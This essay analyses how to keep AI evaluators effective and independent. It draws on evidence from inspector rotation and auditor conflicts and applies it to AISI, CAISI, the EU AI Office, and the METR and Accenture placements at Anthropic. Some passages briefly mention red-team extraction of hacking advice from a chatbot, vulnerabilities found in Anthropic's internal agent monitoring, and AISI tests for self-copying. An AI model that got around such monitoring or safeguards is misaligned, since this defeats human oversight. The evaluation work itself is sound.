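By fiscal year 2023, when routine inspections were common again, the share had returned to about its earlier level. It should have stayed higher if plants had deteriorated badly. This is only mildly reassuring, because many investigators were new and plants often had weeks to prepare. The pause also affected the whole industry at once, so there were no normally inspected plants for comparison. The pause is therefore much weaker evidence about the effects of inspectors' absence than the closures of bank supervisors' offices.

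During the pause, the FDA relied on foreign regulators' reports, asked plants to send records, and occasionally inspected by live video. Some of the records revealed problems serious enough for the FDA to issue import alerts, which can keep a plant's products out of the United States. But the FDA does not accept a records review as a replacement for a routine inspection, and it had to send investigators to follow up on the alerts.

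## What happens when the inspector or auditor is changed

When a US bank supervisor closed a field office, the banks that office had covered got examiners who were both further away and new to them, so studies of the closures could not fully separate the effect of distance from the effect of a new examiner. Restaurants, supplier factories and audited companies often get a new inspector or auditor without any change in distance, so researchers can study whether a newcomer finds more problems than someone who has been there before, and why.

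### Why a newcomer may report more

Suppose a new inspector lists twelve faults at a site where the previous one listed ten. The new inspector may have looked harder because the site was unfamiliar. Or the previous inspector may have noticed all twelve but left two off the list out of goodwill towards the staff. Or the new inspector may be stricter everywhere, and list things that the previous one would not have counted as faults at any site.

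Rotation can bring fresh attention, which raises *d*, the chance of finding a flaw, and weaker ties, which mainly raise *r*, the chance of reporting it at full strength. It does not help with differences in strictness, because the next change may replace a strict inspector with a lenient one.

Researchers can partly tell these explanations apart. Inspectors carry their strictness from site to site, so researchers can measure it at other sites and adjust for it. An inspector's attention can fade after a single visit, while friendship with the firm's staff should take longer to develop and should most affect findings that would hurt the firm.

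### Florida restaurants

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that new restaurant inspectors in Florida reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had reported on a second visit, after accounting for differences in how strict inspectors are and which violations they care about.

Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones. The timing supports this, since few inspectors would become friends with a restaurant's staff in two visits. But an inspector who missed something the first time may also be reluctant to list it the second time, because that would expose the earlier mistake.

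Restaurants are well suited to rotating inspectors because a trained inspector can understand a new kitchen quickly. An evaluator would need much longer to understand how an AI developer trains and monitors its models.

### Factories that supply global brands

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from other companies' factories hire auditors to check for child labour, illegally low wages, blocked fire exits and other breaches of their codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

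The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. It also adjusted for how many audits a factory had already had, because factories tend to improve. A factory's second audit listed about one violation fewer than its first, and its fourth almost three fewer. Returning auditors never carry out a factory's first audit, so without this adjustment they would have looked more lenient than they were. The auditing company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it unlikely that returning auditors went to unusually good factories.

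| Difference between audits | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course | 2% more |

A returning auditor has a small effect, with the average falling from 6.5 violations to 6.2. The effect might be larger if the whole team returned, since the study counted a team as returning even if only one member had been there before.

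Short and colleagues could not tell whether returning auditors overlooked violations or left them out of their reports. They expected both, because auditors tend to recheck the problems they flagged last time and may come to see things as the managers do. Nobody inspected the factories independently, so the true number of violations is unknown. The violation count also gives a blocked exit the same weight as missing first-aid supplies, so it does not show whether returning auditors missed anything dangerous.

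Training made more difference than familiarity. Taking seven extra courses, on skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll, was associated with reporting about one more violation per audit. Auditors who had worked longer for the auditing company also reported more violations, although each further year added less. So auditors reported more as they gained general auditing experience, but fewer as they gained experience of a particular factory. This is also evidence against the idea that auditors new to a factory report more because they are inexperienced and cite every trivial breach.

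The results for female auditors may partly reflect soft information. Auditors told the researchers that most of the factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors. An AI institute choosing whom to send to a developer might similarly consider whom the developer's junior staff would talk to.

### Changing the auditor of a company's accounts

Financial regulators can require a company to accept a new audit partner (the person who leads the audit) or a new audit firm. US rules limit a partner to five years but let the firm stay. According to Pettinicchio's *Empirical evidence* (2020), European regulators require both to change periodically.

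Changing the audit partner seems to achieve little. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied a large group of US public companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that, on average, audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them. After a compulsory change, audit hours rose while fees fell. Some audit firms prepared for the change by having the next partner shadow the current one.

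CPA Practice Advisor reports similar results from a study of 171 partner changes forced by the US rule. The researchers found no material improvement afterwards, and some evidence that serious errors in the accounts became more likely in the first year or years. They urged caution because the sample was small and such errors are rare.

One possible reason is that a new partner usually inherits the firm's files, methods and much of its team, while a new firm brings its own. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined the "key audit matters" in European auditors' reports, which are the issues the auditors consider most significant. The results support changing the firm rather than only the partner, and Federsel suggests that gradual handovers inside audit firms may limit what a new partner can change. However, auditors who choose different issues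 have not necessarily found more errors.

Evidence from Italy, where companies must change audit firms, is less favourable. Cameran, Francis and colleagues, in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming firms spent 17% more hours than normal in the first year but charged 16% less. They later recovered more than the discount through higher fees. The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in an audit firm's first three years than later in its tenure. A company's accounts take time to understand, and the knowledge lost in a change seems to have outweighed any benefit of having a new firm examine them.

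Italian auditors could serve a client for up to three three-year terms. According to a summary from Bocconi University, another group of researchers found that auditors were most conservative in the last term, meaning most careful not to let a company's accounts look too good. If familiarity were the main problem, they should have been most lenient then, after six years or more with the client. The researchers attribute the result to the fact that the auditors could no longer be reappointed and had more reason to worry about lawsuits. The auditors also knew the company better by then, which may have helped.

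An AI institute could use the same incentive by assigning evaluators to a developer for a fixed, non-renewable term. They would then have no reason to soften reports near the end of the term to stay longer, although some might still hope for a job at the developer.

### Who chose and paid the auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what would happen if the plants no longer chose or paid the auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

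In two industrial regions, the experiment covered all 473 plants subject to audits by private firms. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

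Many reports were false under the old system. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements, which would mean the old system reduced *d* as well as *r*.

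Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

Differences in strictness between audit firms cannot explain this result, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. False reports were common under the old system even though it already had a form of rotation, which barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. This rule could not help much when a reputation for leniency also won an auditor business from other plants.

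Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of payment, assignment and repeat measurements, because they introduced them together. Random assignment may also have ended some cosy relationships between plants and auditors. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests that the money itself had an effect. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, so new auditors could explain part of the rise.

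The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues argued that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests, even when they want to be. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can make auditors much more truthful, but these auditors visited each plant for only about three days a year. An evaluator who works inside an AI developer for months may form ties that are harder to overcome with pay.

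AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators and often pay them. A replacement hired under the same arrangement has the same reason to please the developer. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a public body should assign evaluators, pay them from a common fund, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. The second team would need the same access as the first. The plants in Gujarat also had a reason to respond to truthful reports, because the regulator could cut off a polluting plant's utilities and had done so to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. AI developers rarely face such a penalty when an evaluator reports a problem.

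### How long an evaluator should stay

None of these studies shows how long an AI evaluator should stay at one developer, but the model of *d* × *r* shows what the answer depends on. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the evaluator learns quickly for two years and then learns little more, while candour falls faster each year. A newcomer then takes over and has to learn from the beginning.

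| Year at the developer | *d* | *r* | *d* × *r* in that year | Average if the tour ends then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.452 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.390 | 0.436 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.409 |

An evaluator's best single year is the second, but three-year tours have the highest average, at about 0.45. The third year's 0.48 raises the average from 0.438 for the first two years. The fourth year's 0.39 would lower it, so a newcomer should take over after the third year.

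Small changes to the limit on tour length matter little near the best length. Of every 1,000 serious flaws, evaluators on three-year tours would find and fully report about 452, compared with about 437 for tours of two or four years. With five-year tours, the number falls to 409.

The best length depends on how fast evaluators learn and how fast they lose their candour. Each row of the next table changes only *d* or only *r* from the first example, and the figures are again invented.

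| Assumption for years 1 to 5 | 1-year tour | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.38 | 0.44 | **0.45** | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Slower learning: *d* is 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.33 | **0.35** | 0.34 |
| Slower loss of candour: *r* is 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | **0.50** |
| Fading attention: *d* is 0.40, 0.55, 0.48, 0.42, 0.36 | 0.38 | **0.44** | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

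If newcomers learn more slowly, a four-year tour is better, because each one spends longer catching up. If candour falls by only two percentage points a year, a five-year tour is better than any shorter one, and a longer tour would be better still. A limit as long as the NRC's current ten years for resident inspectors makes sense only if candour declines about this slowly or replacements are very hard to find.

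The last row assumes that evaluators start to overlook things once a developer becomes familiar, as restaurant inspectors seem to do and as FDA investigators may do when they return to the same device plant. The best tour length is then only two years, even though candour falls no faster than in the first example.

Rotation does less harm when the handover is good. Some US audit partners shadow their predecessors. If new evaluators did the same, and this raised their first-year *d* from 0.40 to 0.50, two-year and three-year tours in the first example would both average just over 0.48. A fixed end date might help too. If evaluators who knew they were leaving had an *r* of 0.90 in their final year, as the Italian auditors' behaviour suggests they might, tours of three and four years would both average about 0.47.

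An institute could replace these invented numbers with rough measurements. Repeat tests by a second team would show how many flaws an evaluator had missed, and records of dropped findings, like those the OCC now requires, would show whether evaluators were becoming less candid. After several years, the institute could set a tour limit based on how its own evaluators change.

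## Government AI institutes: offices near developers and staff from industry

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute announced that it would open an office in San Francisco, close to OpenAI and Anthropic. It seems never to have done so. The institute, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, still grew and gained access to more models. Its record therefore gives some idea of how much a government evaluator gains from being near developers.

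### The San Francisco plan

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was less than a year old and had just over 30 technical staff, based in London, when it announced an office in San Francisco. Its *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave three reasons: to hire "more top talent", work closely with the US AI Safety Institute, and engage with AI researchers. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, also wanted to engage with the world's largest AI developers, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. The office was to open that summer with a technical team under a research director. AISI had not said how many people it would hire, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

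The Conservative government that made the plan lost power in July. On 29 August, Reuters, citing a source close to the science department, reported that the new Labour government was considering scrapping the office (PYMNTS, *UK’s Government’s AI Strategy Faces ‘Serious Scaling Back’*). Labour was looking for savings and had already cancelled £1.3 billion of technology investment, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh (The News International, *UK reshapes its AI strategy under pressure to cut costs*).

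The government does not seem to have announced a decision, but AISI stopped mentioning the office, which is absent from the reviews its leaders published in November 2024 and December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement with a September 2026 deadline, offers a desk in London or six other places in Britain, and only occasional remote work abroad. The government most likely dropped the plan. A few employees may have worked from California anyway, but there is no sign of the technical team that AISI promised.

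| Date | AISI's staff | Models tested so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | Testing before release had begun |
| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers | At least 5 |
| November 2024 | – | 16 |
| December 2025 | – | Over 30 |
| May 2026 | About 100 employees of all kinds | – |

The early figures come from AI Safety Institute progress reports. AISI hoped to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The 2026 figure includes other staff, so it does not show when AISI reached that target. AISI did not need an office in San Francisco to grow, though one might have made it grow faster.

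### Testing from London

According to Computer Weekly, Politico had reported shortly before AISI announced the office that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access they had agreed to. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that by November 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with AISI to test their most advanced models.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

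AISI can do much of this work from anywhere. Its red team, which simulates attacks on models, took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team sends its results to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Beaumont (2025) says in *Our 2025 year in review* that similar work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in the companies' protections against biological misuse.

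AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their leading models. Staff in San Francisco might have picked up some of this as soft information, but developers would still have decided what to show them. The bank examiners in nearby field offices could demand a bank's loan files, and AISI has no such power.

AISI was already close to one major developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. In late 2025 the two began a research partnership that includes shared data and joint publications. Being in the same city may have helped, but AISI also deepened its work with Anthropic and OpenAI that year, and in the Mythos case a Californian company gave AISI access that it gave no other foreign government.

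In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

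The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can no longer assume it will have access, because it has no legal power to compel companies to share models.

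A San Francisco office would probably not have prevented this, because the developers were responding to their own government and AISI would still have been part of a foreign one. Friendly relations with developers' staff might help AISI get a model a week earlier, but they can't override a request from the White House.

### Recruiting in London

AISI cannot match developers' pay. Most of its offers to red-team researchers in 2026 were between £65,000 and £145,000, and £145,000 is the most that anyone below the senior leadership can earn. Almost half of that maximum is a "technical allowance" on top of a base salary of £74,605. Many employees have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and some describe their time at AISI as a "tour of duty".

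Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined AISI in 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argues that safety research is advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments need to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He was also uneasy that safety work inside a developer makes AI safer but also speeds up its progress.

London also has a growing pool of people to hire. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of organisations that has formed around AISI and the 2023 AI safety summit, including Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. A government institute can therefore help create a labour market outside the developers, though this takes years and the market still draws on people whom developers trained.

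Some good candidates would have joined AISI only if they could stay in California, though it is hard to say how many. AISI can hire people of any nationality for some posts, but it strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorism security check. Applicants usually need to have lived in the UK for several years to pass this check, so a San Francisco office might have had trouble using local recruits on its most sensitive work.

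AISI is physically distant from most developers but socially close to them. Its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and members of its misuse red team may work on projects with teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher in London could therefore test a former employer's safeguards while writing a paper with former colleagues there. Cancelling the San Francisco office did little to reduce these social ties.

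### Senior departures

Two of AISI's best-known technical leaders gave up their full-time roles in 2026, and neither announced a move to a developer. Irving cited family reasons in *Reflections on AISI*, and planned to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An office there might have let AISI offer Irving a way to stay.

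Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons. Leung became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, also in the Bay Area, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that an institute far from the main centre of AI research can lose people for reasons unrelated to money or sympathy with developers. AISI could clarify this by publishing anonymised yearly figures on where its technical staff come from and where they go next. If many went to developers, especially ones they had tested, the case for restrictions would be stronger.

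### The institutes in Washington and Brussels

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with its main campus in Maryland, near Washington. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to models before and after release. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, on the other side of the country.

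CAISI has also had much less money than AISI. The Star puts CAISI's 2026 budget at about $10 million and the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million, or about $480 million. The figures may cover different periods, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

People have moved between CAISI and the industry in both directions. In 2024 it recruited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had since founded a nonprofit, as its head of AI safety. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic. Her move gives people an obvious reason to doubt the institute's findings about Anthropic from her time there, even if those findings were sound, though it does not show that she treated the company leniently.

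The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission in Brussels. In 2025 it reported having more than 125 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Most leading developers are on another continent, but the Commission, unlike AISI, has legal powers under the EU's AI Act over companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to apply from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission uses them.

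If the AI Office's powers work, its staff in Brussels could get information that a friendlier evaluator next door to a developer could not. They would still need to know what to ask for. FDA inspections of foreign drug plants show the difficulty. Investigators had legal authority, but they often arrived with little time and a translator chosen by the plant. The AI Office could combine its powers with visits to developers while keeping its permanent staff in Brussels.

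### How future jobs affect regulators

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on it to stay on good terms with its managers. Economists call this the rent-seeking prediction. The rival "human capital" prediction is that ambitious evaluators will be tougher, because finding problems builds and displays skills that employers will pay for.

DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, tested these predictions on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US securities law. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

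On average, the results fitted the human capital prediction, as lawyers who later joined private law firms had got tougher outcomes. However, there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers in the SEC's Washington office who went on to firms that defend clients against the SEC.

Part of the average result may reflect ability, since law firms want to hire the best lawyers, who also win more. The lawyers also joined firms that defend accused companies, not the companies themselves. A defence firm benefits from hiring a lawyer who was a feared opponent, but an AI developer might be less keen to hire an evaluator who delayed its last release.

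In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used publicly available CVs to track staff moving between US bank regulators and the private sector. More staff left the regulators for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement, and even more people joined the regulators. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer staff should have left in those periods.

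The economists argue that strict and complicated regulation makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks, an explanation they call "regulatory schooling". It makes leniency somewhat less of a worry, but it also gives regulators a reason to favour complicated rules. The study compares flows of workers across states and over time, so it cannot show whether a particular examiner was lenient towards the bank that later hired them.

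Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where the examiners might have hoped to work. These patents were also cited less by later patents, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

An AI evaluator's position partly resembles both the SEC lawyer's and the patent examiner's. A red-team researcher can impress people by breaking a model's safeguards, much as the lawyer can by winning a case, and may also want a job at the company whose product is under review, as the patent examiner may.

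Career hopes could therefore raise *d*, the chance of finding a flaw, but lower *r*, the chance of reporting it in full. An evaluator can show a developer their skill by finding a serious flaw and telling the developer privately, without embarrassing it in public. Staff moving between evaluators and developers, in either direction, might then do little harm to the search for flaws but make published reports milder.

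An institute could let people with no plans to join the industry decide what to publish. It could also record any finding that appears in a researcher's notes but not in the final report, as the OCC now does for certain findings about banks. Neither step would stop an evaluator from concealing a flaw from everyone, but an evaluator who wants to look skilled has a reason to mention it to someone.

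The study of bank regulators also found that more of them left for the private sector during booms, and that regulators' careers had become shorter over time, especially among the better educated. AI companies are booming and want to hire the same people as the institutes. Frequent departures may harm the institutes more than favours to future employers do, particularly if evaluators need a year or more to learn their work.

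### Shares, secondments and later jobs

Shares in a developer can create a stronger conflict of interest than the hope of a job. Ian Hogarth, the tech investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the government, to avoid a conflict. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its value seemed likely to reach $900 billion. At that value, a £1,000 stake from the beginning of 2023 would be worth £225,000, ignoring the new shares the company issued in between.

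Former employees of developers may hold shares too. UK civil servants must declare any shareholdings that their official position could help them profit from, and their department can then restrict their work or require other steps. Outsiders would find it easier to trust a rule that made every recruit sell their shares, as Hogarth did, but selling could cost a recruit far more than the gap in salary, and some would refuse to join.

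US federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. This law would apply to an evaluator who tested a model during job talks with its developer, but not to one who only hopes for a future offer, which is the situation the rent-seeking prediction describes.

Rules on jobs after government service mostly restrict what former officials can do in those jobs. US law permanently bars former officials from representing an employer before the government on specific matters they handled themselves, and senior officials must wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. The UK government can delay senior civil servants' new jobs, or attach conditions to them, for up to two years after they leave. EU staff must notify their institution of any job they take within two years of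 leaving, and the institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

These general rules deal better with lobbying than with leniency. A former evaluator who never contacts the government again could still have softened a report to get a job at the developer. A cooling-off period covering any job at a developer the evaluator had tested would address this more directly, but it would deter some recruits, as would the ban Beim proposed for bank regulators.

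AISI also takes people on secondment from employers they can later return to. If that employer were a developer, the secondee would already have the kind of job that other evaluators hope to get. Secondments between governments carry less risk. In 2024, AISI and Canada's institute agreed to create a way to lend each other staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). This would bring in evaluators with different experience and no ties to the developer being assessed.

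### Criticism of AISI's independence

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in May 2024 that AISI's voluntary arrangements weakened its tests as well as its access. Computer Weekly reported that evaluators had told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current methods suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies favoured tests of performance and of problems that might damage their reputations. AISI also could not block a dangerous model or impose conditions on its release, and the Ada Lovelace Institute thought testing would mean little until a regulator had the legal power to do both.

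AISI accepted some of this, saying that its tests gave only a partial picture and no assurance that a model was safe. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give AISI a basis in law, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later AISI still had to rely on developers' goodwill.

The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that close collaboration with industry lets AISI and developers share information that reduces risks. The vulnerabilities AISI has found are good evidence that cooperation helps with finding flaws, but they are little evidence of whether AISI reports all of them candidly.

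Outsiders cannot easily check whether AISI has softened a report, because it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. When it first published test results in 2024, it did not name the models. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full account of how to get a recipe for a biological weapon out of a chatbot would help anyone trying to make one. A parliamentary committee or a second institute with security clearance could compare the private findings with the published ones.

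The UK government also has its own interest in AI, which it regards as a large economic opportunity. Beaumont says that AISI's closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere is part of broader agreements between those companies and the government. State bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones, apparently because states cared about local lending. A government that wants a developer's investment could similarly discourage its evaluators from publishing bad news, even if they work far from the developer and have no friends there.

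Governments can also change what evaluators look for. When AISI took its new name in February 2025, it stopped working on social harms such as bias. It kept working on the risk of AI escaping human control, although an article in Fortune (2025) said it seemed to have dropped that too. Later that year, AISI built a test for early signs that models could copy themselves, and in 2026 it was recruiting for a team that studies how to control AI systems. The work on bias ended because ministers changed AISI's remit, without any developer having to persuade an evaluator to ignore bias.

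## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic

Government institutes do most of their model testing from their own offices. In March 2026 Anthropic let an evaluator from METR work inside the company for three weeks, and in October it gave a team of six from METR an ongoing placement there. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, across the bay from Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, on very different terms.

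### From a pilot to a standing team

A METR employee who came to Anthropic in March examined part of the company's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it permanently. They would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei wanted all leading developers to do the same, as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. When he made the announcement, a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, publicly accusing it and OpenAI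 of gambling with people's lives, and the industry had disclosed a series of incidents involving AI agents.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's summary does not mention any right for evaluators to work on the premises, see internal systems or publish, so a company could probably keep the pledge by commissioning the kind of remote testing that developers already allow. Amodei's promise went much further but applied only to Anthropic.

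### The terms for METR's team

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started to receive employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Using company equipment may reduce the security risk. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year, though it believed they had not accessed anything sensitive.

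Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic has the right to redact material before publication. For the two reports that METR published on 5 November, this right covered any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

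Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion fairly well. It took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic, although it used free tokens (the units in which developers measure model use), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

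Operational dependence is harder to avoid. METR acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. It could keep operating if it fell out with any one of them, but only Anthropic can let it see Anthropic's internal systems.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each, which is far more than METR has to spend.

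Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called "our largest ever deployment", according to Anthropic. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, the finding could hurt a product that their colleagues sell.

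| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Type of organisation | Nonprofit | Commercial consultancy |
| Payment from Anthropic | None for the autumn assessment, but free tokens | Paid directly |
| Other dealings with Anthropic | Access and tokens for its wider research | Joint business group, large customer |
| Publication | METR controls its conclusions, Anthropic can redact | No common reporting standards when announced |

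Anthropic's fees could matter to Faculty's evaluators and their managers, even though they may matter little to a company as large as Accenture. The joint business group also has an interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. This arrangement does not seem to meet Anthropic's own test of financial independence.

Anthropic admits that paying Accenture directly is not ideal. It thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither kind of funding yet exists for this purpose (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A pooled fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment would probably help less if Anthropic still chose its own evaluators.

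If two evaluators examined the same things, each could expose what the other had missed. Having two also means that if relations with METR broke down, Anthropic could end METR's access and still have outside evaluators in the building. Anthropic is working with a third evaluator, SecureBio, and in October was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

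### Doubts about METR's independence

Four days after Amodei's essay, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it was too close to Anthropic, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

The first charge rests on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR was also working from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of the developers' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. METR was therefore already socially close to Anthropic when its team moved in, and working there adds daily contact with the people whose work the team judges.

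Staffing has grown since the March pilot but is still modest. METR's autumn assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks (about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks), compared with three in March. The standing team of six is half the size of the smallest team that the New York Fed said it kept at a large bank in 2014. Those banks were much bigger than Anthropic, but their business changed more slowly than an AI developer's.

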